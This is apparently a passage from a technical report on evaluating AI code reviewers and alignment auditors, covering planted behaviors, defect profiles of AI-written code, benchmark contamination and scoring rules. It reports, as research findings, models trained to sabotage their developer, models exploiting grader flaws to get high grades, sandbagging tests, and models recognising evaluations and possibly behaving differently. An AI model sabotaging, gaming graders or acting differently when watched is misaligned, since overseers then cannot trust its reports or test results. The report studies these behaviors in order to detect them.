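Planting behaviors is useful because nothing else gives certain ground truth. A list of natural behaviors, like a repair record, would contain only those that somebody had found. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that, where a known mechanism exists, a method should have to recover it before anyone applies the method to a model they do not understand. This is a sensible minimum, since there is little reason to trust an auditor with a subtle behavior if it misses a strong, clumsily planted one. Testers can also make planted behaviors harder to find by training one model to imitate another, which takes few resources and produced the hardest cases in the *Lottery* study.

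Some evidence suggests that auditors tested this way can also find natural behaviors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an Anthropic agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviors also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which the model's conversations tended to drift. Nobody knows what share of Claude 4's unwanted behaviors the agent found. There does not seem to be a comparison for AI models like the one in Wireshark, where static analyzers found injected bugs far more often than existing ones.

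A tool can also do well because the planted behavior was added recently. Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviors it has learned. It raised the AuditBench agent's success to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. Their baseline figures differ from those in the current AuditBench paper. They then tried a simpler version of the add-on on two AuditBench behaviors. The model described these behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when they were new, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already present before the add-on was trained. Both behaviors were planted, so this only imitates the natural case, but a habit from early training would also be present before the add-on was trained.

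Natural misbehavior may also consist of many related habits. Shenoy's team applied the add-on to a model whose trainers had taught it dozens of ways to exploit flaws in an automated grader. The add-on revealed 16 of 52 such behaviors but never their shared goal of getting a high grade. AuditBench gives each model one distinct behavior, so it does not test whether an auditor can connect many behaviors to a common goal.

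A high AuditBench score is therefore good evidence that an auditor can recognize a distinct behavior added late in training when it knows there is one to find. The auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is one, so the tester also needs to measure how often it raises false alarms. This requires including models with nothing planted in them, as the sandbagging game did. Those models still have some quirks of their own, so the tester has to check each accusation before counting it as false.

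Testers can also use models that are more like the ones auditors will face. Anthropic tested its own audits on three versions of an internal model. It had trained them to sabotage the company, mostly during internal use, but not to hide the sabotage. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already withhold information on sensitive topics, so no behavior has to be planted. Testers can check the models' answers against known facts. But the censorship is deliberate, and an auditor that can get around it may still miss unintended behavior.

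## Checking whether seeded faults resemble defects in AI-generated designs

A suite of only realistic faults can still give a misleading score if it contains them in the wrong proportions. Measures such as the coupling rate, which Wang and colleagues used to evaluate their fault writer SMART, compare seeded faults with individual real bugs and do not measure whether the proportions are right. To choose the proportions, a tester needs a defect profile, which lists the kinds of defects in AI-written code and how common each kind is. The largest profiles available come from static analyzers, so they omit defects that analyzers cannot detect.

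### Human and AI versions of the same functions

In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects with versions that three models wrote from each function's written description. They ran Pylint on the Python code, PMD on the Java code, and the security analyzer Semgrep on both. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) later added 280,518 C functions.

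Newer models have replaced all of those in the comparison, which used the April 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. For C, it used the open model gpt-oss-20B instead of ChatGPT.

The table shows what share of each author's security warnings belonged to some of the common types, calculated from the published counts.

| Language and weakness | Human | ChatGPT or gpt-oss | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
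|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: poor checks for exceptional conditions (CWE-754) | 51% | 4% | 1% | 24% |
| Python: OS command injection (CWE-78) | 9% | 34% | 27% | 21% |
| Java: sensitive information in log files (CWE-532) | 32% | 23% | 39% | 44% |
| Java: debugging code left in (CWE-489) | 17% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| C: buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 50% | 47% | 34% | 38% |
| C: race condition (CWE-362) | 5% | 11% | 13% | 10% |

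In Python, a suite that copied the mix of faults in human code would have far too few command injections to test a reviewer of these models' code. In Java, the difference is mostly in the number of warnings. DeepSeek-Coder's code triggered 76,678 security warnings and the human code 11,677, but the most common types made up fairly similar shares of both.

The totals are harder to interpret because the human functions were about twice as long. In C, for example, gpt-oss's code had 23% fewer buffer-overflow warnings than the human code, but about 40% more per line.

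Improta and colleagues suggest that the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. That is plausible, but they infer it from the functions' length. A human function may also be longer because it does things that its description doesn't mention, which a model could not have known to include.

### The circularity of counting with analyzers

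Many analyzer warnings do not point to defects. Nearly half of the 429,247 Pylint warnings about human code concerned access to "protected" parts of an object, which programmers often do deliberately. The models' most frequent Python warning was the unused argument, an input that a function accepts but never uses. Qwen2.5-Coder's code had 213,264 of these, compared with about 27,000 in the human code.

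An unused argument can mean that a function leaves out part of its job, but it can also be harmless. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ChatGPT function that looks for the most frequent piece of a text between a minimum and a maximum length. The function never uses the maximum, which an earlier study classed as a quality problem. But it only needs to check pieces of the minimum length, because a longer piece cannot occur more often than a shorter piece inside it.

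An analyzer without access to the requirements cannot determine whether a function meets them. Improta and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured correctness. They had no tests for nearly 800,000 functions extracted from their original projects.

Testing a static analyzer on a suite built from defect counts that static analyzers produced is circular. The suite leaves out the defects that those analyzers miss, so a new analyzer isn't penalized for missing them too, and a person or language model that can find them gets no credit.

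Which problems appear most common in agent-written code depends heavily on how they are counted. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran the analyzer SonarQube on bug fixes that coding agents had written and developers had accepted into Python projects. Most of the issues concerned maintainability, while functional bugs were less frequent but severe. A study by Haider and Zimmermann, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found that people reviewing agents' code comment most often on whether it works correctly. The two studies examined different sets of code, but one would expect static analysis and human review to emphasize different problems.

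### Defects found by running or reading the code

Tests can reveal a wrong result whatever its cause. For example, *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) uses web applications in PHP, JavaScript and Python that come with functional and security tests, and counts a project as a success only if it passes both sets. This avoids the circularity, although the tests can still miss faults their writer did not think of.

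Gao and colleagues surveyed 126 studies. Their survey first appeared in December 2025 and now extends to June 2026. Of the studies that described their methods, 39% ran the code, 35% used static analysis and 28% had people inspect the code; some used more than one method. Functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, appear in 83% of the studies, and syntax errors in 48%.

These percentages can't serve as the proportions for a suite. They count studies, so a paper that reports a single functional bug has as much weight as one that reports a thousand. The survey also excludes papers mainly about security, and 85% of its studies examined GPT models. Its examples are more useful for deciding which kinds of defects a suite should include:

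- **Misread requirements.** A rental contract gave its amounts in US dollars, but the program that a model wrote for it treated every amount as Ether, a cryptocurrency.
- **Missing cases.** A ChatGPT function swaps two items in a list but does not handle a position outside the list.
- **Invented interfaces.** Models call functions or import packages that do not exist. Few of the studies identified invention as the cause of a bug, so the survey gives no rate for it.

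People have also classified such bugs by hand. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a study of 333 bugs in Python code from Codex, CodeGen and a third system. The study sorted the bugs into ten patterns, including misinterpretations, missing corner cases and invented objects. These systems are several generations old, so the patterns are more likely than their frequencies to apply to newer systems.

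In a related survey of 34 developers and researchers, respondents considered most of the patterns easy to identify, except for misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted cases. If the respondents are right, a suite without these kinds of defects is missing some of the hardest ones to find.

### Pull requests from coding agents

Most of this evidence concerns short functions that a model wrote in one attempt. A coding agent works inside an existing project, where it can run the tests and revise its code before it opens a pull request.

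*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests by five agents with those by people. On several measures of code quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. A single profile of "AI-written code" could therefore be wrong for the agent a company uses.

Whether a pull request was accepted or rejected is also a poor guide to whether it contained a defect. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another study in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent, so a tester who labeled every rejected one as faulty would mislabel many of them. Accepted pull requests are not reliable examples of correct code either, because 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review.

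Later repairs are more promising. Rahman and Shihab found that developers change agents' code less often than human code, but those changes are more often corrections than adaptations to new needs. These corrections could supply pairs of faulty and repaired code, with the usual bias toward defects that somebody noticed.

### AI-written hardware descriptions

For chip designs, the best evidence comes from exercises in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A program called a test bench tests whether each answer is correct by feeding inputs to the design and checking its outputs. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 17 models ten attempts at each of 156 exercises. The models had no tools and could not correct their answers.

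The table shows the results for some of them. A rule violation is code that parses but breaks a rule of the language, for instance by using a variable of the wrong kind. The last column is the share of failed attempts that parsed and broke no language rules but behaved wrongly.

| Model | Does not parse | Rule violation | Wrong behavior | Correct | Wrong behavior, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
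| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 6.4% | 90.8% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.4% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 86.3% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 81.7% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.3% | 0.1% | 6.2% | 64.4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.5% | 4.6% | 23.5% | 15.4% | 28% |

Ordinary design tools catch the first two kinds of failure, so a suite for testing reviewers should contain only designs with the third. One example is a counter that should run from 0 to 9 but counts to 10 before restarting, because the model checked for the wrong limit.

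Claude Opus 4.6 produced roughly 100 designs with wrong behavior, but about two-thirds of them came from the few exercises it never solved in ten attempts. As with Juliet's variants, there are fewer distinct mistakes than faulty designs, so any profile of this model's errors is very rough.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated designs from five models, collected 306 faulty ones, and classified them by cause by hand. They attribute 41 to a lack of Verilog knowledge in the text, although the counts in their table add up to 47. One model was supposed to count how many of two bits were 1, but it read the two bits as a number, so "10" gave 2 instead of 1. Another wrote a few of 256 required branches and put a comment in place of the rest.

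Zhang and colleagues attribute the other 85% or so to misread specifications, but some of those specifications were ambiguous. One asked for a circuit that detects any change in a signal, then ended by asking only for changes from 0 to 1. The model's design detected only changes from 0 to 1, and it failed because the reference design detected any change. A reviewer who approved the model's design would not clearly be wrong, so a tester should leave such cases out or correct the specification.

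*EstRTL* (2026) examined designs by four models, including GPT-4o, and found that the most common errors affected only one or two lines. It judged that an average of 49% of the errors were obvious ones that a human hardware engineer would be very unlikely to make. A comparison with engineers' actual mistakes would be better evidence. If the judgment is right, a suite based on human mistakes would leave out about half of these models' errors, though probably the half that is easier to spot.

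The exercises are small, self-contained circuits. A full chip can also fail because two modules were designed with different assumptions about each other, and these studies do not measure how often AI systems make that mistake.

### Defects with no seeded counterpart

Juliet, mutation and the injection tools cover some of these defects well and others not at all.

| Defect in AI-written code | Nearest seeded fault | Main difference |
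|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit or comparison | Mutant with a changed operator or value | Little, for a single change |
| Command injection or buffer overflow | Juliet case or injected bug | Juliet's programs are much simpler |
| Missing check or case | Mutant with a block of code removed | The rest of the program was written with the block in place |
| Unused argument | Mutant without the statement that used it | The mutant lost something useful, while the AI version may be harmless |
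| Invented function or package | None | Juliet's C and Java programs have to compile, and injectors need a program that runs |
| Misread requirement, carried out consistently | None | A mutant changes one place and leaves the rest as it was |

A tester can easily seed a call to an invented function by replacing the name in a real call with a plausible one. Many such faults would be too easy for a late review, because the compiler or the first test that reached the call would expose them.

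Misread requirements are harder to imitate with seeded faults because the code implements the misreading consistently. In the rental program, every amount is in Ether, so no line contradicts another. If someone changed a single amount in a correct program, a reviewer could notice the mismatch without reading the contract.

One way to seed this kind of fault is to change the requirement and leave the coding to someone who doesn't know about the change:

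1. Take a clear requirement, such as "signal whenever the input changes".
2. Change one part of it, for example to "signal whenever the input rises from 0 to 1".
3. Have a programmer or model implement the changed version, including the comments and tests.
4. Run tests written for the original requirement, to confirm that the new design fails them.
5. Give the assessor the new design together with the original requirement.

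The resulting design is wrong but consistent. This also avoids part of the problem with asking a model for a bug, because the author believes the code is right. However, the tester still chooses the misunderstanding, which a model might not make on its own.

### Reweighting the score

If a suite has the right kinds of faults in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct the score without building a new suite. The tester measures recall separately for each class of defect, then averages the results, weighting each class by its share of the defects in the code that the assessor will review.

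| Class | Recall | Share of the suite | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Faulty checks | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Memory errors | 90% | 60% | 10% |

Recall on the suite = 0.1 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.6 × 90% = 82%

Expected recall on the target = 0.6 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 90% = 57%

Both calculations use the same assessor. Its expected recall drops by five percentage points for every ten percentage points of the mix that shift from memory errors to omissions.

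The correction depends on accurate target proportions. Suppose the tester gets them from an analyzer that detects 5% of the omissions, 40% of the faulty checks and 80% of the memory errors. Out of 100 defects in the target, it reports 3 omissions, 12 faulty checks and 8 memory errors. Omissions then seem to make up 13% of the defects, although the real share is 60%. The "corrected" recall comes out at 78% because the circularity has removed most of the correction.

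Reweighting can also make the overall score less precise when it gives more weight to a class with few faults. A suite of 50 faults with this mix has only five omissions. If the assessor finds two of them, its recall on omissions is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 77%. Because omissions make up 60% of the target, that uncertainty alone could put overall recall anywhere from 40% to 79%. Seeding more faults in the classes that are common in the target is therefore worthwhile, even if the tester plans to reweight the score afterwards.

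Reweighting cannot correct for a defect class that the suite lacks. If misread requirements make up 20% of the target's defects and the suite has none, the assessor's recall on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the other classes keep the same relative proportions, overall recall could be between 46% and 66%.

The method also assumes that the faults in each class are as hard to find in the suite as in the target. Suppose half of the seeded omissions are missing checks that the surrounding code makes obvious, and the assessor finds 70% of them. The other half are features that are missing entirely, and it finds 10% of those. Its average on omissions is 40%, as in the table. If 90% of the target's omissions are missing features, its recall on omissions there is 16%, and its overall recall is 43% instead of 57%.

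The tester could split omissions into two classes, but each new class needs its own faults and target share. Difficulty can also vary within the smaller classes, as it apparently did among Wireshark bugs with the same complexity rating. As with injected bugs, the best check is a trial run on a small set of natural defects from each class.

### How quickly a profile dates

Improta and colleagues turned their comparison into CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks on which the older models' code had triggered many warnings. They then gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which was released in May 2026. The older models had written functions about half as long as the human ones, but Opus 4.8's functions on these tasks averaged 79% to 99% of the human length, depending on the language. Its code had 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human code, and the mix of warning types was also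 similar.

The security profile had changed less. Semgrep flagged 28.0% of Opus 4.8's Python answers and 15.5% of the human ones. It reported 26 command injections in the model's Python code and 8 in the human code, so a suite seeded with extra command injections would still have suited this model. The tasks are unusually difficult by design, so these rates don't apply to ordinary code. Like any analyzer's counts, they also omit defects the tool can't detect.

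The Verilog results show a similar change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, rule violations fell from 7.6% of attempts to 0.6%, while wrong behavior rose slightly, from 15.6% to 16.6%. Wrong behavior grew from two-thirds of the failures to nine-tenths. Gao and colleagues see the same trend in older GPT models, with fewer low-level errors and more prominent mistakes of logic and meaning, but they caution that the number of bug types reported for a model depends partly on how many people studied it.

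Liu and colleagues conclude that training models on Verilog removes syntax errors but makes deeper failures worse. In one comparison, the code written for 97 exercises mostly failed to parse before training. After training, the code was mostly correct for 67 of them and mostly behaved wrongly for 27. But code that does not parse never reaches the test bench, so the training may have exposed these mistakes without causing them. In either case, a reviewer has different defects to find in code written after training.

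The tools around a model can change its defect profile as much as a new model does. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale produced 17 faulty designs without corrections. When they added reference material on Verilog, checks for unclear specifications and repeated debugging, its success rate on the benchmark rose to 98.1%, which would leave about three faulty designs out of 156. A suite of seeded faults modeled on the original 17 would mostly contain mistakes that the system now corrects before anyone reviews the design.

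Published profiles usually lag behind these changes. The 2025 comparison, for example, used ChatGPT answers from two years earlier. A tester can get a more current profile by collecting recent work from the model and tools in use, running independent tests on it, and having people read a random sample of the code that passes. Even 50 natural defects would help. If 30 were omissions, the true share would probably be between 46% and 72%, which is enough to show that a suite with 10% omissions has the wrong mix.

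## Keeping the answers out of the assessor's training data

Contamination is the presence of test material or its answers in an AI assessor's training data. It lets an assessor score well from memory, without analyzing the code.

### How a suite leaks

A public suite can reach the training data in several forms. The faulty code was often public before anyone found the defect. The labels are in the suite's files or in vulnerability databases, and the fixes are in the project's later history. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* that bug fixes and tests often reappear in blogs, academic papers and other repositories. Removing the suite from the training data therefore leaves other copies of the answers there.

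*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) distinguishes leaks of the test's text from leaks of its labels. Either can happen in a model's initial training or in later fine-tuning.

*Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) suggests that leakage matters less for bug repair because training data seldom contains a bug alongside its fix. Leakage is still a problem when the assessor is a reviewer, because a model that has memorized the repaired file word for word can detect where the faulty version differs, even if it never saw the two together.

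### Clues inside Juliet

Juliet's programs can give away the answer even to a model that has never seen the suite.

| Clue | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | "FLAW" | Where the defect is |
| Markers for leaving code out when compiling | OMITBAD, OMITGOOD | Which code is faulty |
| Function and variable names | "bad", "good", "G2B" | Which code is faulty |
| Printed messages | Text containing "good" or "bad" | Which code is faulty |
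| File, class and package names | CWE89_SQL_Injection | The type of defect |

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) deleted the comments and replaced the revealing names with random ones. Deleting comments also removes any instance of CWE-546, "suspicious comment", because the comment is the defect. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) singles out CWE-546 as a source of bias for the same reason.

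*ROMEO* (2021) uses the same defect type to check for leftover clues. It converts Juliet to assembly language, which has no comments, so nothing in the code should separate the faulty CWE-546 cases from the clean ones. The test set had 6 faulty cases and 25 clean ones, so a detector that calls them all clean is right 81% of the time. One that did much better would probably have found a clue the researchers had overlooked. This check can still miss clues that appear only across a whole collection, as with the reused host circuits in Trojan tests.

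### How to detect contamination

A tester can search a model's training data when it is public. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) found 80% of the projects behind Defects4J in The Stack, a public code collection that several developers have trained models on.

Searching training data for a single bug is harder than searching for a whole project. *Model See, Model Do?* used an index that splits each file into consecutive, non-overlapping 50-character sequences, ignoring spaces, and stores a fingerprint of each. A search text must have at least 99 characters (50 + 50 − 1) to guarantee that it contains a complete stored sequence. Most one-line bugs are shorter, so the researchers included the surrounding code. For 67% of their bug-fix pairs, the index contained neither the buggy nor the fixed version. A match shows that the model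 could have been trained on the code, but not that it memorized it.

If the model's developer keeps the training data secret, the tester can check how well the model completes the suite's code:

1. Take a repaired file from the suite and choose evenly spaced starting points.
2. At each point, give the model the preceding code and have it predict the next five tokens.
3. Calculate the share of predictions that match the file exactly.
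4. Repeat the test on code written after the model's training, and compare.

The last step is necessary because code is repetitive. Models in the 2024 study correctly completed an average of 47% of the sequences in new Java projects. Requiring an exact match is also strict. Llama 3.1 lost credit on one Python file for putting a line break inside brackets, which makes no difference to the program.

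The other method measures how predictable the model finds the code. For a file of n tokens, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

NLL = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low value means that the code was familiar or simply conventional, so this method also needs fresh code for comparison. Tokens differ between model families, so a tester should compare values only within one family. The method requires token probabilities, which the developers of closed models generally don't provide.

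### From Defects4J in 2024 to newer models

The clearest case in the 2024 study was codegen-multi, a model from 2022. It completed 82% of the sampled five-token sequences in Defects4J, about 34 percentage points more than in new Java projects. Its NLL was 0.15 on Defects4J and 5.63 times as high on the new projects, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 86% and 43%. In one file, it reproduced the rest of the developers' solution word for word, including the comments.

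Newer collections generally leaked less. On GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023, the models' completion scores were close to those on new projects. But codegen-multi also predicted the code in SWE-bench Lite unusually well, although the collection came out after the model. Some of its bug fixes date from 2017, so the age of the defects matters more than the age of the collection.

Llama 3.1 showed little sign of memorization. The version with 70 billion parameters had an NLL only 1.27 times as high on GitBug-Java as on Defects4J. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the model's much larger training set, which makes it less likely to memorize any one file.

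Some researchers have relied heavily on this result. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, cite it and add that their debugging system fixed at most 32.5% of the Defects4J bugs, whereas a system that had memorized the solutions should have fixed nearly all of them. However, their system could have memorized some of the fixes. The researchers also used GPT-5 and other models that the 2024 study had not examined.

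De Koning's team tested newer models by rewriting bugs without changing what the code does, for example by renaming variables or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. A model that understands a bug should be able to fix both versions. They asked seven models to fix each version ten times. The table shows average success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
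|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | not reported | not reported |

All seven models did significantly worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs. No change on GitBug-Java was statistically significant, but those averages cover only 15 to 37 bugs per model.

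The way bugs were selected exaggerates the drops somewhat, because the averages include only bugs that the model fixed at least once in the original version. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt. The bug passes this filter 65% of the time, and when it does, the model's average success rate on it is about 15%. Repeating the test on unchanged code would bring the average back to 10%. This effect cannot exceed ten percentage points, so it does not explain Llama's 16-point drop, but it could account for part of the smaller ones.

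A model might also do worse on rewritten code for reasons other than memorization. In the four open models, the drop was largest for the files with the lowest NLL, as one would expect if the models had memorized them. But in three of the four, the drop grew again for the least familiar files, probably just because the models' predictions there were uncertain and easily disrupted.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and there do not seem to be comparable measurements for the strongest models of late 2026.

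### The source of a claim about Juliet

Korda and Evron (2026) warn in *OpenAnt* that high scores on Juliet may reflect memorization. As part of their case against synthetic suites such as Juliet, they report that detection accuracy was 10.5% higher on these than on real-world collections. They attribute this figure to the PrimeVul study and to a paper whose first author they list as Yang.

The figure comes from *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (Khare, Dutta and colleagues, 2023). It is an average over 16 models, and the synthetic material includes both the Juliet and OWASP Benchmark suites. Khare and colleagues removed obvious hints before the test, so the labels in the table above probably don't explain the gap.

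The gap is weak evidence of memorization because the real-world material came from CVEfixes, where about half of the "vulnerable" labels are wrong. If half of a sample is labeled "vulnerable" and all the "safe" labels are right, a perfect assessor would score only about 75% on accuracy. Juliet's programs are also simpler, and the researchers left out its cases that span several files. Each of these differences could produce a gap even if no model had been trained on Juliet.

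### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Removes clues in the code | Prevents recall of answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names and comments | Mostly | No | Also removes information that reviewers normally have |
| Rewriting the code | Partly | Partly | Someone must check that its behavior is unchanged |
| Using defects newer than the training data | No | Until a newer model arrives | Constant collecting, with few cases at a time |
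| Keeping the suite private | No | While it stays secret | Outsiders cannot check the labels |
| Seeding new faults for each test | No | Yes | New faults need checking every time |

Renaming takes little effort, and a language model can do it. *LLM4Vuln* (2024) used GPT-4.1 to change the function names, variable names and comments, but not the statements. A model that remembers the structure of the code could still recognize it. In De Koning's experiment, renaming alone seldom lowered the success rate, but combining it with structural changes did lower it.

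Structural changes are riskier. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports that, in a manual check, 23 of 39 published transformations that were supposed to preserve a program's meaning did not. For example, when a tester turns a "for" loop into a "while" loop, the step that advances the counter moves to the end of the loop. An instruction to skip to the next round now skips that step too, so the loop may never end, and the tester has added a defect that isn't in the answer key.

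Defects4J-Trans applies this remedy to 483 Defects4J bugs. It became public in October 2024, after DeepSeek-V3 was trained. In *CausalRepair*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used that model in three repair systems and counted the correct fixes.

| System | Original bugs fixed | Rewritten bugs fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 157 | 97 | −38% |
| ReinFix | 236 | 200 | −15% |
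| CausalRepair | 313 | 289 | −8% |

The paper also gives 146 as the first system's total on the original bugs, which would make its drop 34%. ReinFix retrieves related information for the model, and CausalRepair gives it the statements that led to the failed test. Without that help, the model may have relied more on memory, or the rewritten code may have been harder for it to interpret. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization is unlikely to be the sole reason for CausalRepair's success, which seems right.

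A tester can separate these explanations by applying the same rewriting to bugs that the model cannot have seen. Any drop on those bugs is due to the rewriting, and a larger drop on the old bugs suggests memorization. De Koning's comparison with GitBug-Java comes close to this design, but GitBug-Java's bugs date from January to October 2023 and GPT-4o's training data extends to October 2023, so the model may have seen them.

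Any collection chosen by date can eventually end up in the training data of newer models. *ConDefects* (2023) used programs written after September 2021 because ChatGPT's training data ended then, but later models could have trained on all of them. Defects4J-Trans is now public too, so it offers less protection with models trained after its release.

A private suite stays out of the training data as long as nobody leaks it. Cheng and colleagues list encryption and strict access limits among the precautions. If the assessor runs on its developer's servers, each test sends the questions to that developer, so the tester needs an agreement that forbids training on them.

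Seeding new faults for every test prevents the assessor from memorizing the answers, but Pushkar and colleagues warn that model-written faults may come with a sudden change of style that assessors learn to notice. The faults also have to be new each time. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* treats DebugBench as safe from leakage because GPT-4 planted its bugs, but that protection weakened once the collection was public.

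Korda and Evron avoid test suites and instead count the previously unknown vulnerabilities that their system finds in real projects. The system reported 190 and reproduced 144 by running an exploit. This is good evidence that it can find new vulnerabilities, but it doesn't provide an estimate of recall.

### When the assessor recognizes a test

Even if new or private faults keep the answers out of an assessor's training data, the assessor may still detect that it is being tested. It might then search more thoroughly than it does in everyday reviews, or assume that there must be a defect to find.

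*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains a possible example. The researchers removed the hints from 100 Juliet programs, rewrote the code, and counted a report as correct only if it also identified the right cause. Average F1 across ten models fell from 53% to 27%. If the original programs contained their hints, part of this drop comes from removing them.

Claude Sonnet 4 improved, however, when the prompt named the type of defect to look for. Its recall rose from 52% to 79%, while its precision fell from 51% to 46%. The researchers found that its answers explicitly identified the rewriting, and they suggest that its training had prepared it for such changes. The odd-looking code may also have made it more likely to report defects, which would explain the higher recall and lower precision.

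Developers report similar awareness in tests of their models' conduct. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests reveal about behavior elsewhere. The company's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs of such awareness. These findings are a good reason to check how often a code reviewer recognizes a seeded fault, which none of them measures.

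One check is to give the assessor defect-free code both in the test and in its ordinary work. If it opens more files or reports more problems in the test, its test score probably does not reflect its ordinary performance.

A better solution is to put the faults into ordinary work, as radar stations did with artificial aircraft. The assessor gets a seeded pull request through the usual system, with the usual instructions and file access, among many unaltered requests. It then has little to distinguish the test from a normal review, provided that the author's name, the description and the coding style also look normal. Because the faults appear about as rarely as real ones, an assessor that assumed every request was faulty would raise many false alarms.

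Seeding faults into live pull requests is slow. A company that reviews 1,000 pull requests a month and seeds one in a hundred gets ten results a month, so a sample of 50 takes five months. If the developer updates the model during that time, the results will cover more than one version of the assessor. Someone also has to keep a secret list of the seeded faults and make sure none reaches the released product.

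## Scoring reports when the defect list is incomplete

The tester has to decide which of the assessor's reports match a listed defect and what to do with the rest, some of which may correctly describe natural defects that nobody has listed.

### Matching rules

A script can do the matching if the reports have a fixed format. *RealVuln* (2026), a test of security scanners, accepts a report if it names the right file, gives an acceptable CWE number and points to within ten lines of the listed defect. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but a scanner gets no credit if it reports only the line where dangerous input enters the program and the list gives the line where that input does harm, more than ten lines below. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a security company, is much more lenient, accepting any report of the same vulnerability type, even in a different file, so an assessor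 could earn credit for a defect it missed.

Matching by cause avoids both problems but takes judgment. *PROBE* treats two reports as the same bug if fixing either one would also fix the other. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026), which tested an auditing tool on Ethereum software, requires the same root cause and impact. The paper accepted a report about an unchecked column number as a match for a listed issue, but rejected one about columns that skipped a cryptographic check, because its cause was different.

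For each bug in Wireshark, NIST's analysts gave each tool one of five ratings:

- **Miss:** the tool gave no relevant warning.
- **Hint:** a warning could indirectly lead a reviewer to the bug.
- **Partial:** the tool gave a related warning at one of the key steps leading to the bug.
- **Alternate:** the tool reported the same bug on a different branch of the code.
- **Match:** the tool reported the full series of steps.

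Delaitre and colleagues counted the last three as finds. The table shows recall on the 75 bugs at other cutoffs, calculated from the published ratings.

| Tool | Hint or better | Partial or better (NIST's rule) | Match only |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| C | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| B | 25% | 17% | 3% |
| F | 19% | 16% | 1% |
| E | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| H | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| G | 12% | 11% | 3% |
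| K | 12% | 11% | 7% |

Tool F ties with E and H under NIST's rule, but 11 of its 12 matches were partial, so it comes last if only full matches count. Tool D overtakes Tool C if hints count. The right cutoff depends on who will use the reports. A developer who knows the code may need only a hint, while an automatic repair tool probably needs the full explanation. The tester should choose the cutoff before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could mean choosing which tool wins.

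### AI judges

Matching hundreds of reports by hand is slow, so many testers use a language model, as the Airbnb researchers did. Models do this well when the reports are detailed. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. In the other two cases, the judge rejected true matches, an error that makes measured recall slightly too low. The researchers also checked every match the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found only one mistake.

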